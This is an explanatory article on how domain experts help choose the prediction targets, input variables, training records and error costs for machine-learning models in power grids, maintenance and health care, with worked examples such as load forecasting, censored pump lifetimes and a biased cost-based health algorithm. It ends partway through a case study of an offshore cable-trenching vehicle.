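# Domain experts and the choice of training variables for AI models in safety-critical infrastructure

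## How a trained model comes to inform an operating decision

Power grids, water works, railways and hospitals depend on operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Their operators now also use machine-learning models to forecast demand, flag machines that are likely to fail and suggest actions to the people on shift. Such a model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the formula to past records. Engineers in critical infrastructure have used these models for many years, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with eight partner agencies.

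Before a computer fits a model, people decide what the model should predict, what information it gets and which records to fit it to. One person seldom has all the knowledge these decisions require. A data scientist knows how to fit and test models, while a domain expert, such as a control-room operator, maintenance engineer or clinician, knows the physical system and how it runs.

### A forecast of tomorrow's demand

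*Load forecasting*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE, explains that generators must produce electricity at the instant customers use it, and that producing too much or too little costs money. Some power stations need many hours to start, so a control room has to use a forecast to decide today which of them will run tomorrow, a decision called unit commitment. Forecasts from an hour to a week ahead inform this decision, along with bids in the day-ahead market, while forecasts for the next few minutes are used to balance supply and demand automatically.

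Engineers at Grid-India, which operates India's national grid, have built a model that forecasts the country's total electricity demand in each five-minute block of the coming day. *ANN Based Day Ahead Forecasting Model for All India Demand* (Patel, Subhlaxmi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, a feed-forward neural network, which uses a chain of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps to turn one list of numbers into another. The demand being forecast is the target, and the input variables, or features, are demand at earlier times, weather at several locations, and indicators for special events.

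Each past block with complete data makes one training example, which consists of the inputs *x* and the label *y*, the demand that the grid's monitoring system recorded. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model *f* until *f(x)* is close to *y* on average over the training set. A common measure of closeness is the mean squared error, the average of (*f(x)* − *y*)², which counts one miss of 4 GW as heavily as sixteen misses of 1 GW. A flexible enough model can reduce this error almost to zero by memorising quirks of the records, so developers keep other examples out of training and use them as a test set. The error on the test set is a better measure of the model's accuracy than the error on the training set.

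Patel and colleagues developed their network on records from 2024, tested it on January 2025, and concluded that it can support short-term forecasting in operation. The 2024 records are less varied than their roughly 105,000 examples (288 blocks a day) suggest, because neighbouring blocks are nearly identical and the year includes only one monsoon and one Diwali. Testing only on January also gives little evidence of how the network would perform in the heat of May.

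Labels can also differ from the quantity they are meant to measure. NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, forecasts demand at each grid supply point, where the high-voltage network hands power over to a local one. The meters there record the flow of power. Rooftop solar panels and other small assets behind the point reduce that flow but send NESO no data, so the record understates what households and firms consumed. According to the slides for NESO's *Forecasting Stakeholder Focus Group* (2026), NESO also does not correct the recorded values it trains on for actions its own control room took on the local networks, so on days with such actions the labels partly reflect what the control room did.

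### Conditions outside the records

A model with a good test score will probably perform about as well in use if future days resemble those in the records. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in which the model is used. The inputs may leave the recorded range, as in an unprecedented cold snap, or they may look ordinary while the relation between them and demand has changed. The pandemic changed that relation. A mild weekday in April 2020 had ordinary temperatures, but offices and factories had shut, and grid operators had no similar event in their past load curves to work from, as the trade outlet Verdict recounts.

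Fitting a model to past records does not protect against errors outside their range, as an invented example shows. Suppose a region's records stop at −5 °C, and within them each further degree of cold adds 1 GW of demand. One formula continues that slope below −5 °C, another flattens out, and a third gets steeper. All three match the records equally well, so they have the same training error. The type of model determines which one the developer gets. A linear formula continues the slope, whereas a model built from decision trees predicts roughly the same demand at −15 °C as at −5 °C. An engineer who knows that many heat pumps switch on electric resistance heaters in deep cold would expect demand to climb faster than either model predicts, but the data scientist could not have learned this from those records.

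Real storms have caused similar forecast errors, though the cause is rarely as clear. Winter Storm Elliott reached PJM, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, on 23 December 2022. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM had forecast about 127,000 MW for that day, but load reached about 136,000 MW because rapidly falling temperatures coincided with a holiday weekend. PJM's day-ahead forecast for 8 a.m. on 24 December was 119,745 MW, which was 8.62% too low according to slides by Sotkiewicz. PJM's records presumably included both cold days and holiday weekends, but the combination was unfamiliar at that severity and in December. *Load Forecasting Initiative*, from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, concludes that modern methods are accurate on average but can struggle in events like Elliott, and proposes to improve the training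 data.

People who plan from experience have the same trouble. *Optimized SVR Framework for Electric Load Forecasting* (2025) cites a study of Texas in the winter of 2021, when peak demand exceeded the grid operator's extreme planning scenario by 15 GW, or 22%. That scenario was a planner's bad case, not a model's forecast for the next day.

Large forecast errors can also have causes other than missing records. In January 2026, PJM's day-ahead forecast was off by an average of 1.73% over all hours and 1.87% at the daily peak (Smith and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*). On four days the error at the peak exceeded 3%, and the largest error was 7.65%. PJM attributed three of those days to temperatures that were colder or warmer than expected. The fourth followed a holiday, when demand stayed low despite the cold. A day-ahead demand model relies on forecast temperatures, so even one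 that captures the relation between temperature and demand exactly will fail if those temperatures are wrong, and more cold days in the training set would not have prevented this.

A trained model's accuracy is not guaranteed when conditions depart from the familiar pattern, but its forecast can still be right. Hydro-Québec, the Canadian utility, began using deep neural networks in production in October 2023 after five years of research, and it still runs its older mathematical models beside them. During a heatwave on 22 May 2024, the oldest of those models predicted the usual fall in load, which never came. An operator had to correct that forecast by 1,500 MW, while the neural network forecast the load correctly. This example is a single day from the company's own assessment, as reported by Verdict, and the network may have learned from hot days in other years.

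### From field sensors to the maintenance plan

Demand forecasting is only one use of AI. Engineers commonly describe an industrial control system with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment and networks in levels from the physical process up to the company's offices. CISA maps the uses of AI onto these levels roughly as follows.

| Level | What sits there | What models do there |
|---|---|---|
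| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Little directly; the devices supply the readings for training |
| 1 | Local controllers that regulate a single process | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory control of a process or line, with the operators' screens | Models pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
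| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including historians (databases of past readings) | Models predict maintenance needs and offer recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business and enterprise networks | Language models and software agents help with workflow; other models analyse operating data alongside office data |

Day-ahead demand forecasting and predictive maintenance both fit best at level 3, among the tools that support operators' decisions. The terms "target", "input" and "label" apply to both. CISA gives a fictional example in which a company wants to be warned of generator failures 30 days in advance, using sensor readings and maintenance records. The target is a failure within the next 30 days, the inputs are the readings, and the label would have to come from the maintenance log.

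Levels 0 to 3 mostly hold predictive models, for which the choice of variables matters most. Language models, which generate text in response to a prompt, typically stay at levels 4 and 5 and may work on data that the company exports from the control network. CISA says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can fabricate plausible but false answers. A talk abstract on Hydro-Québec's work (Argonne National Laboratory, 2025) similarly described load forecasting as mature enough for everyday operations and generative models as something that might widen the uses of AI later.

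An advisory model does not control equipment directly, but it affects how equipment is run through the people who act on its output. At NESO, operational forecasters interpret the forecasts and communicate them to the control room (NESO, *Energy Forecasting Strategy*, 2025). At Hydro-Québec, a person intervenes when the neural network differs greatly from the older models. Before and during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, PJM expected load to pass its all-time winter record of 147 GW, and it managed its oil-fired plants to save oil for the forecast peaks. Load then stayed below 140 GW. PJM's possible explanations were temperature forecasts that were much too cold and buildings that closed because of the storm, according to *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a review from PJM's independent market monitor.

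Other models act without human review. *Day-ahead forecasting of losses in the distribution network*, by Dalal, Mølnå and colleagues, describes a low-stakes example. Nordic utilities must declare each day how much electricity they expect their grids to lose the next day, and the Norwegian company TrønderEnergi automated that declaration with a trained model. A bad forecast there costs money but does not open a circuit breaker. A model that changes a controller's settings is riskier, because a fault can escalate before an operator notices it. CISA advises caution with such systems and recommends building in points where a person has to intervene. An unusual condition missing from the training records is therefore more dangerous at level 1 than at level 3, where a forecaster may check the number against conditions outside and overrule it.

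### The people and their four choices

The owner of the infrastructure decides whether to use a model and pays for it. "Operator" can mean the company that runs the system or the person at the control desk, but only the person at the desk is a domain expert in the sense used here. Data scientists build the model, either in-house or at a vendor. A regulator sets rules or measures performance from outside. Other groups can also be involved. Hydro-Québec's forecasting model came out of a collaboration between its research centre, its forecasting and network-control unit, its energy traders, its distribution and IT teams and the AI institute Mila, according to a promotional profile, Innovations of the World's *HYDRO QUÉBEC*.

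One vendor's choice of inputs could affect many control rooms at once. S&P Global reported in 2023 that software from one company, Itron, forecast about 65% of the peak load across nine North American grid operators. A grid operator can spread that risk by using several vendors, as MISO does in running the grid in much of the central United States. Each vendor's forecasts have their own biases, and Jiang, Ghesmati and colleagues (2026) built another model to combine them, though the combined forecast still depends on variables that the vendors chose.

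Together, these people settle four things, whether or not anyone writes them down. One is the target, the quantity the model predicts. "Demand" could mean the flow at a grid supply point or the consumption behind it, for the nation or for a town. A national total is little help to control room operators concerned about voltage in one region.

Domain experts also help choose the model's inputs. NESO lists weather, season, calendar, tariffs, sporting fixtures and popular television programmes among the drivers of consumption. Temperature is an obvious input, but a televised final is included only if someone who has seen demand jump at half-time asks for it. This is presumably how models like Grid-India's came to include indicators for special events.

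Someone then has to decide which years and meters the records should come from and what corrections to apply. The pandemic months are the only examples of a shut-down economy, but they also teach the model a pattern that may never return. Deciding whether to adjust the records from days when the control room intervened is similar, and requires someone who knows what the control room did.

The remaining choice is the set of conditions that the model has to handle, which engineers call its operational design domain when they state it formally. Developers can easily make this choice by default, since a model will accept any input. Performance measures may not prompt them to choose deliberately either. The British energy regulator, Ofgem, has agreed metrics with NESO that compare NESO's recent day-ahead errors with the average of the previous five years, but NESO concedes that changes in average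 error do not directly reflect the effect on its other measures of performance. A model could do well on average and still be badly wrong on the one freezing holiday weekend in the period. Developers can specify that weekend beforehand only if someone knows that such days strain the grid.

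## Choosing what the model predicts

A utility that wants warning of pump failures has to tell its data scientist which database entries count as failures, but often none do. NESO's meters do not record the consumption behind a grid supply point, and a pump's records rarely show when it wore out. The data scientist then trains the model on a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe from those that someone could measure but, for practical reasons, has not. A utility can never find out when a pump it scrapped would have failed, but it can buy a meter for a target of the second kind.

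The choice of what the model predicts comes before the others because the developer uses the same labels for training and testing. A model that accurately predicts a bad proxy gets a good test score, and the developer then judges every later choice of inputs and records by that score. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) calls it brittle to evaluate a model against one proxy as if it were the ideal target, since the result depends heavily on the proxy chosen. Someone who knows the infrastructure has to judge the proxy separately from the test score.

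Guerdan and Chancellor (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care for *Measurement as Bricolage*. The interviewees wanted a target that was simple, predictable, portable and affordable as well as valid, and some replaced a candidate target when it proved hard to predict. Such a replacement can go badly wrong in maintenance. For example, crew visits that follow a calendar are very easy to predict but reveal little about which pump is about to fail.

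### What a work order records

A list of failures drawn from a maintenance log can include routine work. In *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) used a language model to clean up 16,316 work orders, which authorise and record maintenance jobs, from 280 wind turbines over about nine years. They had selected only orders coded as corrective or predictive work, yet some of the technicians' notes described routine servicing, inspections or resets. The language model's corrections were not fully reliable either. When the team checked a sample of the job types it had changed, they approved only 65% of the changes.

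The label "Replace gearbox" was on 101 orders. The company operating the turbines knew roughly how many gearboxes it had replaced and thought this was too many, so the team read all 101. They found that 48 were the main account of a replacement, 34 were further accounts, possibly of the same jobs, and nine described replacements that someone had planned or suggested. The rest were administrative, related or unclear. A data scientist who relied on the label would have counted about twice as many replacements as the notes support. The team had no independent asset register to confirm even the 48.

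A confirmed replacement does not prove that the old part failed, because the work order may not describe its condition. People who read the same reports can also disagree about what failed. Malyi and colleagues cite earlier work in which two organisations classified the same turbine reports, and the ratio between their failure rates for a given subsystem ranged from 0.71 to 3.5.

One remedy is to require agreement between sources. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) counts an event as a failure if at least two of three sources support it: the operators' logs, the fault codes from the machine's controller, and the maintenance records. Domain experts review the ambiguous cases. Planned maintenance does not count as failure, and the model may use the maintenance schedule as context only if it was available at prediction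 time, which avoids one form of leakage. The two-source rule probably misses some real failures that only one source recorded, so it works better at plants whose operators keep good logs.

### Parts replaced before they fail

Suppose a crew replaces a working pump after four years. The record shows that the pump would have lasted more than four years, but not how much more. Statisticians call this lifetime right-censored. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) describes right-censoring as the dominant case in predictive maintenance, because modern equipment is reliable and observation periods are short.

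An invented fleet of 100 pumps shows what a data scientist can get wrong. Ten pumps fail in the first year. At the end of that year the crew removes 30 working pumps for unrelated building work, which leaves 60, and 12 of those fail in the second year. What share of pumps would last two years? Treating the 30 removals as failures gives 48 survivors out of 100, or 48%. Discarding them gives 48 out of 70, or 69%. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method for censored data, instead multiplies the survival rates of the pumps at risk in each year:

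(1 − 10/100) × (1 − 12/60) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

The 30 removed pumps count as survivors of the first year and then drop out of the calculation. This works only if they would have failed at the same rate as those left in place. If the crew had removed them because they sounded rough, 72% would be too optimistic. The database may show the same removal code in both cases, so the data scientist has to ask the crew.

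In *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling*, Ganesaraman and Kulkarni (2026) apply the correction to a fleet in which the operator replaces each machine when it fails and all machines together at fixed intervals. Every joint replacement adds one censored lifetime per machine. Their algorithm estimates the distribution of lifetimes with Kaplan-Meier and then picks the interval with the lowest expected cost. They prove that its choice converges on the cheapest interval, and in numerical experiments it consistently beat algorithms that estimate the costs directly. The proof assumes identical machines that fail independently, and the experiments used no field data. Their analysis also shows that an operator can use records from one interval to estimate the cost of any shorter interval, but not of a longer one. If a fleet is renewed every three years, its records contain no evidence about how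 machines fail in their fifth year.

Parii, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Lifespan of Industrial Printheads with Survival Analysis*, used field data from the manufacturer Canon. About 70% of the lifetimes were censored, mostly because the printheads were still running. They compared five methods that allow for censoring and found that Kaplan-Meier did best. But first they needed Canon's engineers to explain why some printheads showed implausibly heavy use and to set cut-offs for removing them. These printheads had probably been in printers that were not connected to the company's servers. The team also removed printheads that were faulty on arrival, which seems right for forecasting wear, though a model that forecasts warranty claims would need to include them.

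The amount of information lost to censoring depends on how the part degrades. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) derives this for damage that grows as a power of time. With an exponent of 3, the paper's typical value for bearings, most of the visible damage comes late. Watching only the first half of each bearing's life retains 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the information about its condition, so a developer would need 32 times as many bearings to make up the loss. For a part that degrades exponentially, the first 60% of life retains 96%. These figures are theoretical, but they are a reason to ask a maintenance engineer how the wear progresses over time before collecting another year of records from parts that the crew always replaces early.

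### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

An older case from medicine shows the effect of a bad proxy most clearly. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that US health systems used to find patients for a programme meant to give people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year.

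Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted cost well, in that Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But at the 97th percentile, the score at which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in annual costs than White patients with the same number of illnesses, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and trusted it less. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs. In a simulation that swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed, the Black share of the selected group rose from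 17.7% to 46.5%.

The team then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table shows what the top 3% of patients by each model's score accounted for.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
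| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models perform acceptably by the usual measures, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

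The new label is also a proxy, because an illness enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same gap, so the finding probably does not depend on how doctors code illnesses.

Human review did little to help. Doctors saw the scores and could consider other patients for the programme, and the group that enrolled was 19.2% Black. Random enrolment among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The forecasters and engineers who check models in infrastructure may do no better if a score measures the wrong thing for every site. For instance, a utility that ranked substations by past repair spending would underrate those its crews seldom visit, and an engineer looking at one substation's score would have no obvious reason to object.

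### The cost of being wrong in each direction

Even with a good target, someone has to decide which errors are worse. Mean squared error penalises a forecast 300 MW too low as much as one 300 MW too high. But a control room that schedules too little power may have to buy more at a high price or, in the worst case, cut customers off, while scheduling too much mostly wastes some money.

Let each unit of shortfall cost c_u and each unit of surplus c_o, and suppose the forecaster raises the forecast q by one megawatt. If demand turns out higher than q, the extra megawatt saves c_u. If not, it wastes c_o. Raising the forecast pays until the two balance:

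c_u × P(demand > q) = c_o × P(demand ≤ q), so P(demand ≤ q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o).

The best forecast is therefore a quantile, a level that demand stays below with a given probability. If a shortfall costs nine times as much as a surplus, that probability is 9/(9 + 1), so the best forecast is the 90th percentile. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 300 MW, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations, or about 384 MW, above the median.

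Under these assumptions, forecasting the 90th percentile costs 56% less on average than forecasting the median. But its mean squared error is more than two and a half times as large, so a team that ranked models by mean squared error would reject the cheaper forecast.

Developers can train for a quantile directly by penalizing the model c_u for each unit its forecast is too low and c_o for each unit it is too high, which is called pinball loss. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) uses the same cost formula but warns that training for a single high quantile can inflate forecasts systematically. It trains for several quantiles at once and limits over-forecasting. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) keeps the scheduled power at the median and adds a separate reserve as the safety margin. The operator pays for the reserve whether or not it is needed, so the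 best size is the quantile 1 − c_R/c_S, where c_R is the cost of a unit of reserve and c_S that of a unit of shortfall. At a ratio of 0.1 this is again the 90th percentile, and the operator accepts a shortfall in 10% of cases. The quantile applies to the largest deviation over the whole period, since the reserve has to cover the worst moment.

Keeping the margin separate from the forecast seems better for a control room. An operator who doesn't know that a forecast is already biased high may add a second margin, and the cost ratio can change from day to day with the amount of spare plant available.

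The formula also assumes that every megawatt of shortfall costs the same, which is false on a grid. Reserves can absorb a small miss, but the 9,000 MW by which load exceeded PJM's forecast during Winter Storm Elliott was a different kind of problem. The normal curve is convenient, but it may describe such days poorly. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (2026), which compares methods on areas of the New York grid, points out that the tails of the error distribution determine both how often reserves fall short and how badly. A planner who has lived through a shortage can help a data scientist decide how large a shortfall can get before a straight-line cost stops being reasonable.

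### Alarms that leave time to act

An alarm goes off when the predicted probability of failure passes a threshold, and the costs of errors determine where to set that threshold. *A Cost-Sensitive Transformer Model for Prognostics Under Highly Imbalanced Industrial Data* (2024) reports that a dataset on air-pressure systems in Scania trucks assigns a cost of 10 to each false alarm and 500 to each missed failure. If a truck has probability p of failure, raising the alarm has the lower expected cost when 500p is greater than 10(1 − p), or when p exceeds 10/510, about 2%. Many classifiers use a threshold of 50% by default and would miss most of the trucks worth checking.

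At exactly 2%, though, mechanics would find nothing wrong with 49 trucks out of 50. The cost formula assumes that every inspection is equally thorough, but a crew that has had 49 wasted trips may not look very hard on the fiftieth. A maintenance supervisor could reasonably ask for a higher threshold than the formula gives.

According to *SCANIA Component X Dataset* (2024), Scania's own experts set the costs for a later dataset, ranging from an unexpected roadside breakdown to the needless replacement of a working component. In *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) report that a model built on the assumption that wear never reverses had lower total costs than earlier methods. This ranking depends on the costs the experts set, and a fleet with cheap roadside assistance might rank the same models differently.

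A warning also has to come early enough to act on. In CISA's fictional generator example, the model predicts whether a failure will occur within the next 30 days. An alarm one hour before the breakdown counts as correct, and so does one 29 days before. If a replacement part takes 40 days to arrive, even the earliest correct alarm is too late to prevent the outage. A better label for that plant would mark failures between 40 and 90 days ahead, and the developer should test the model only on those failures.

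Predicting failures further ahead is harder because early signs of wear are fainter. A longer prediction window can also make a model look better than it is. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction* notes that a longer window is more likely to contain a failure, so the share of positive labels rises. More alarms will then be right by chance, so a developer cannot fairly compare the precision of a 30-day model with that of a one-day model.

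The people who know these costs and times usually work in different departments. A maintenance planner knows how long it takes to book a crew and a crane, but the purchasing department knows the part's delivery time. Control-room operators know how quickly a power station can start and what they can do if it doesn't, while the trading desk knows the price of power bought at short notice. Finance staff can estimate the cost of lost production. Possibly none of them knows what an outage costs the customers who lose supply, since that loss doesn't appear in the company's accounts, and a regulator may have to set a value for it. The data scientist typically has none of these numbers, but a model trained without them still has a ratio of costs built in, which is one to one with mean squared error or a 50% threshold.

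## Turning expert knowledge into input variables

Once a developer has chosen the target, they need to find out what influences it. A plant's sensors may record hundreds of quantities, and the useful input may be the difference between two of them, or the value of another several minutes earlier. The people who run the equipment often have a good idea which inputs matter. The developer collects the causes they suspect, records how each would show up in the data, encodes it as a variable, tests it, and keeps or rejects it.

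### Collecting suspected causes

An interview is the simplest way to start. The developer takes an operator or mechanic through past incidents and asks what they noticed first and what they now wish they had checked. Interviews bring out knowledge that nobody has written down. But people remember dramatic incidents best, so engineers also use methods that cover the equipment systematically.

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works back to its causes. Suppose a cooling pump stops. Either its bearing has seized or it has lost power, and it loses power only if the mains and the backup supply both fail. A data scientist using a model that simply adds up the effects of its inputs therefore needs to include an extra variable for the two supplies being out at once.

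Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction, from each component to the consequences of its failure. Experts usually do it in facilitated workshops, according to *From Documents to Database* (2025). Using a table format set by the international standard IEC 60812, they record what each part does, how and why it can fail, and what effect the failure has. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) criticises these tables because their chains of causes are too short. This is a drawback for early warning. If a clogged filter starves a bearing of oil, the bearing overheats and then seizes. A table that lists only "overheating" as the cause would lead the developer to choose the bearing's temperature as an input, although the pressure drop across the filter would have given an earlier warning.

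Plant drawings can fill in some of the missing connections between sensors and equipment. A piping diagram or grid map shows which sensors are upstream of the equipment and how far away they are. The developer will need this information to estimate delays.

Expert knowledge can go into a causal graph, a drawing with an arrow from each cause to its effect and no loops. Twenty quantities allow about 2²⁴⁰ such graphs, too many to compare, so experts have to rule most of them out. *Causal knowledge engineering* (2024), a case study from the pandemic, says a group workshop can comfortably handle three to eight experts in one session of two to four hours. As an alternative, it suggests a series of one-to-one sessions, which stop a dominant colleague from steering the answers. The Delphi process, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, also prevents this, but it suits graphs poorly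 because most experts need a modeller's help to draw one.

Even with help, experts find causal graphs hard to draw. *DoWhy* (2021), which describes a software library for causal analysis, reports that some confuse correlation with causation, and that even experts sometimes do not understand the system well enough. Kling (2024), in *Co-Developing Causal Graphs with Domain Experts Guided by Weighted FDR-Adjusted p-values*, suggests drafting the graph from the experts' beliefs, then plotting statistics from the data on its arrows and revising it until expert and modeller agree. The order seems important because an expert who sees a strong correlation first can probably think of a mechanism to explain it.

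Experts also know about records outside the sensor system. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) describes a demand model whose inputs include the megawatts tripped under a load-shedding service. The model's developers took these figures from the Alberta grid operator's outage reports. Someone unfamiliar with the service would see only unexplained drops in demand.

### Combining several experts' judgements

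Experts may disagree about a number that the data cannot supply, such as how long a leak would take to reach a sensor that nobody has installed yet. The standard formal answer is an opinion pool. Each expert *i* gives a probability distribution *P*ᵢ, and the pool is their weighted average:

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

The easiest choice is to give every expert the same weight. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites some evidence that equal weights do about as well as other schemes, or only slightly worse.

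Cooke's classical method sets the experts' weights by testing them on seed questions, whose answers the facilitator knows but the experts do not. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator wrote seed questions about past price changes. Each expert privately gave a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. An expert's weight is the product of two scores, one for calibration (whether the ranges contain the true value as often as they should) and one for informativeness (how narrow the ranges are). *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of such methods, notes that experts who score below a chosen threshold get no weight.

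The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. In an invented test with ten seed questions, nine true values fall inside a control-room operator's ranges, split about evenly above and below her best estimates, and one lies above her range. Her score is about 0.68. For a maintenance engineer, five values fall inside his ranges, two below and three above, so his score is about 0.014. Even if his narrower ranges gave him three times her informativeness score, she would get 94% of the weight. When the weights are this uneven, the result depends heavily on the seed questions, and it is harder to write ten good ones about a pump than about food prices.

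The evidence for Cooke's method is weaker than it looks. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison by Cooke and Goossens in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But they measured success with the same formula and seed questions that were used to set the weights, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the weights would do on new questions.

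SHELF, a method from Sheffield, relies on discussion instead. The experts first judge alone and then agree on one distribution with a facilitator's help.

Causal graphs are harder to combine than numbers. If three experts vote on each pair of variables, different majorities may say that A causes B, that B causes C, and that C causes A, even though no single expert drew a loop. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) instead proposes asking each expert about pairs of variables and then searching for the graph that best fits all the answers.

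Pooling experts' opinions shows what they believe, but they may all share the same mistake. If a belief can be tested against the records, the developer should test it instead of relying on pooled opinions.

### A record for each variable

For each suspected cause, the developer records enough detail for someone else to build and check the variable. The table shows what this record might contain for outdoor temperature in a day-ahead demand model. *Benchmarking State Space Models, Transformers, and Recurrent Networks for US Grid Forecasting* (Hong and Lee, 2026) supplies the physical details.

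| Field | Entry for outdoor temperature | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Heating demand rises below about 18 °C, cooling demand above it | Nobody notices when the fitted effect has the wrong sign |
| Sensor | Weather stations near the main cities | One remote airport stands in for millions of customers |
| Unit | °C, hourly average | Readings in Fahrenheit slip in from one station |
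| Delay | 2 to 6 hours, depending on the mass of the buildings | The model pairs demand with the wrong hour's temperature |
| Availability | Only as a forecast when the control room plans the next day | The model trains on measurements that it will not have in use |

A forecasting model can only use variables that are available when the forecast is made, which can rule out most of a dataset. *Improving Wind and Solar Power Prediction with Efficient Wrapper-based Feature Selection* (2026) uses records from an offshore wind turbine with 46 legitimate variables, including rotor speeds and operating temperatures. Only 15 of them, such as wind speed and time of day, would realistically be available when someone forecasts the turbine's output. The other 31 may correlate strongly with power and would be fine for checking how the turbine is running now, but forecasting would require future values,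 such as tomorrow's rotor speed, that aren't yet known.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, considered from the start whether their input variables would be available in a real control room. They wanted to predict whether operators would respond correctly to alarms, and had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Eye trackers and brain-wave caps are too intrusive for daily work, so the team predicted from behaviour that a real control room could log. They defined each variable by the signals used to measure it. In one scenario, reaction time runs from the start of the fault until the operator switches a nitrogen valve from automatic to manual. That definition works in the simulator, where the fault starts at a known time, but it would need changing in a real plant, where the log shows only when the first alarm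 went off.

The record should also explain gaps in the readings. In *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry*, Mahamadou Saley, Moyaux and colleagues (2025) studied equipment that samples nuclear material. Experts on the equipment knew that all the sensors stop sending data at the same time during planned maintenance, so the team deleted those periods. When a single sensor lost data in transmission, they filled the gap with averages from earlier cycles. With these and other expert rules, they kept about 860,000 of 865,715 observations, whereas standard cleaning kept 790,000.

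### Encoding the cause

A variable often has to change shape before a model can use it. Demand is high in both cold and hot weather, so a linear model with temperature *T* as its only weather input has to fit one slope to both and may conclude that temperature hardly matters. Splitting *T* at 18 °C solves the problem:

H = max(0, 18 − T) and C = max(0, T − 18).

At 8 °C, H is 10 and C is 0, and at 28 °C, H is 0 and C is 10. The model can now learn separate effects for heating and cooling. To allow for the delay, the developer can calculate H and C from the average temperature two to six hours earlier. Variables that describe an earlier moment or period are called lagged variables. *A Lightweight Multi-View Approach to Short-Term Load Forecasting* (2026) notes that forecasters have long picked a few lags of load and temperature instead of giving the model every past hour.

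Some expert rules translate directly into yes-or-no variables. In the nuclear equipment, a needle valve is at fault if the internal pressure does not drop below 50 hPa in the first five minutes of sampling. The rule specifies a sensor, a unit, a threshold and a time window, and it applies only in the sampling mode. A variable that ignored the mode would also indicate faults during heating.

Replacing measurements with categories can also help. *FI-TW* (2026), a dataset that links Finnish train delays to weather, has 11 basic weather measurements, which its compilers used to build 69 rolling-window summaries and 40 indicators of weather scenarios. *Predicting Train Delays in Finland Using Machine Learning and Weather Data* (2026) tested these variables at Oulu station. The model that used the scenario indicators had a root mean squared error of 8.5 minutes, about 14% below the alternatives,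 including a model that used all the variables. More inputs give a model more chance patterns to fit, which may be why the full set did worse. The result comes from one station and one type of model, so it may not hold elsewhere.

### Seven beliefs about a cable trencher

Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026), in *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied the whole procedure to expert beliefs. They studied a remotely operated vehicle that buries power cables at offshore wind farms. It loosens the seabed with water jets and pushes the cable down with a guide at its rear. If the force on the cable passes a safety limit, the guide retracts. This may leave the cable too shallow, in which case the crew has to make an expensive second pass. Engineers therefore plan cautiously. On one export cable, the vehicle's productivity was 56% higher than the advance study had predicted.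 The researchers wanted to warn operators of load peaks on the guide early enough for them to react.

The main data came from Kaskasi II, a wind farm with 42 cables in mostly sandy soil. About 650 sensor channels recorded once a second. Some gave depths and others elevations, so the team converted them all to four defined quantities. The crew's daily reports were too coarse to show when trenching took place. For one cable, they covered nearly three hours, but the sensors showed that trenching began many minutes into that period. The team used the vehicle's position to find when it was advancing.

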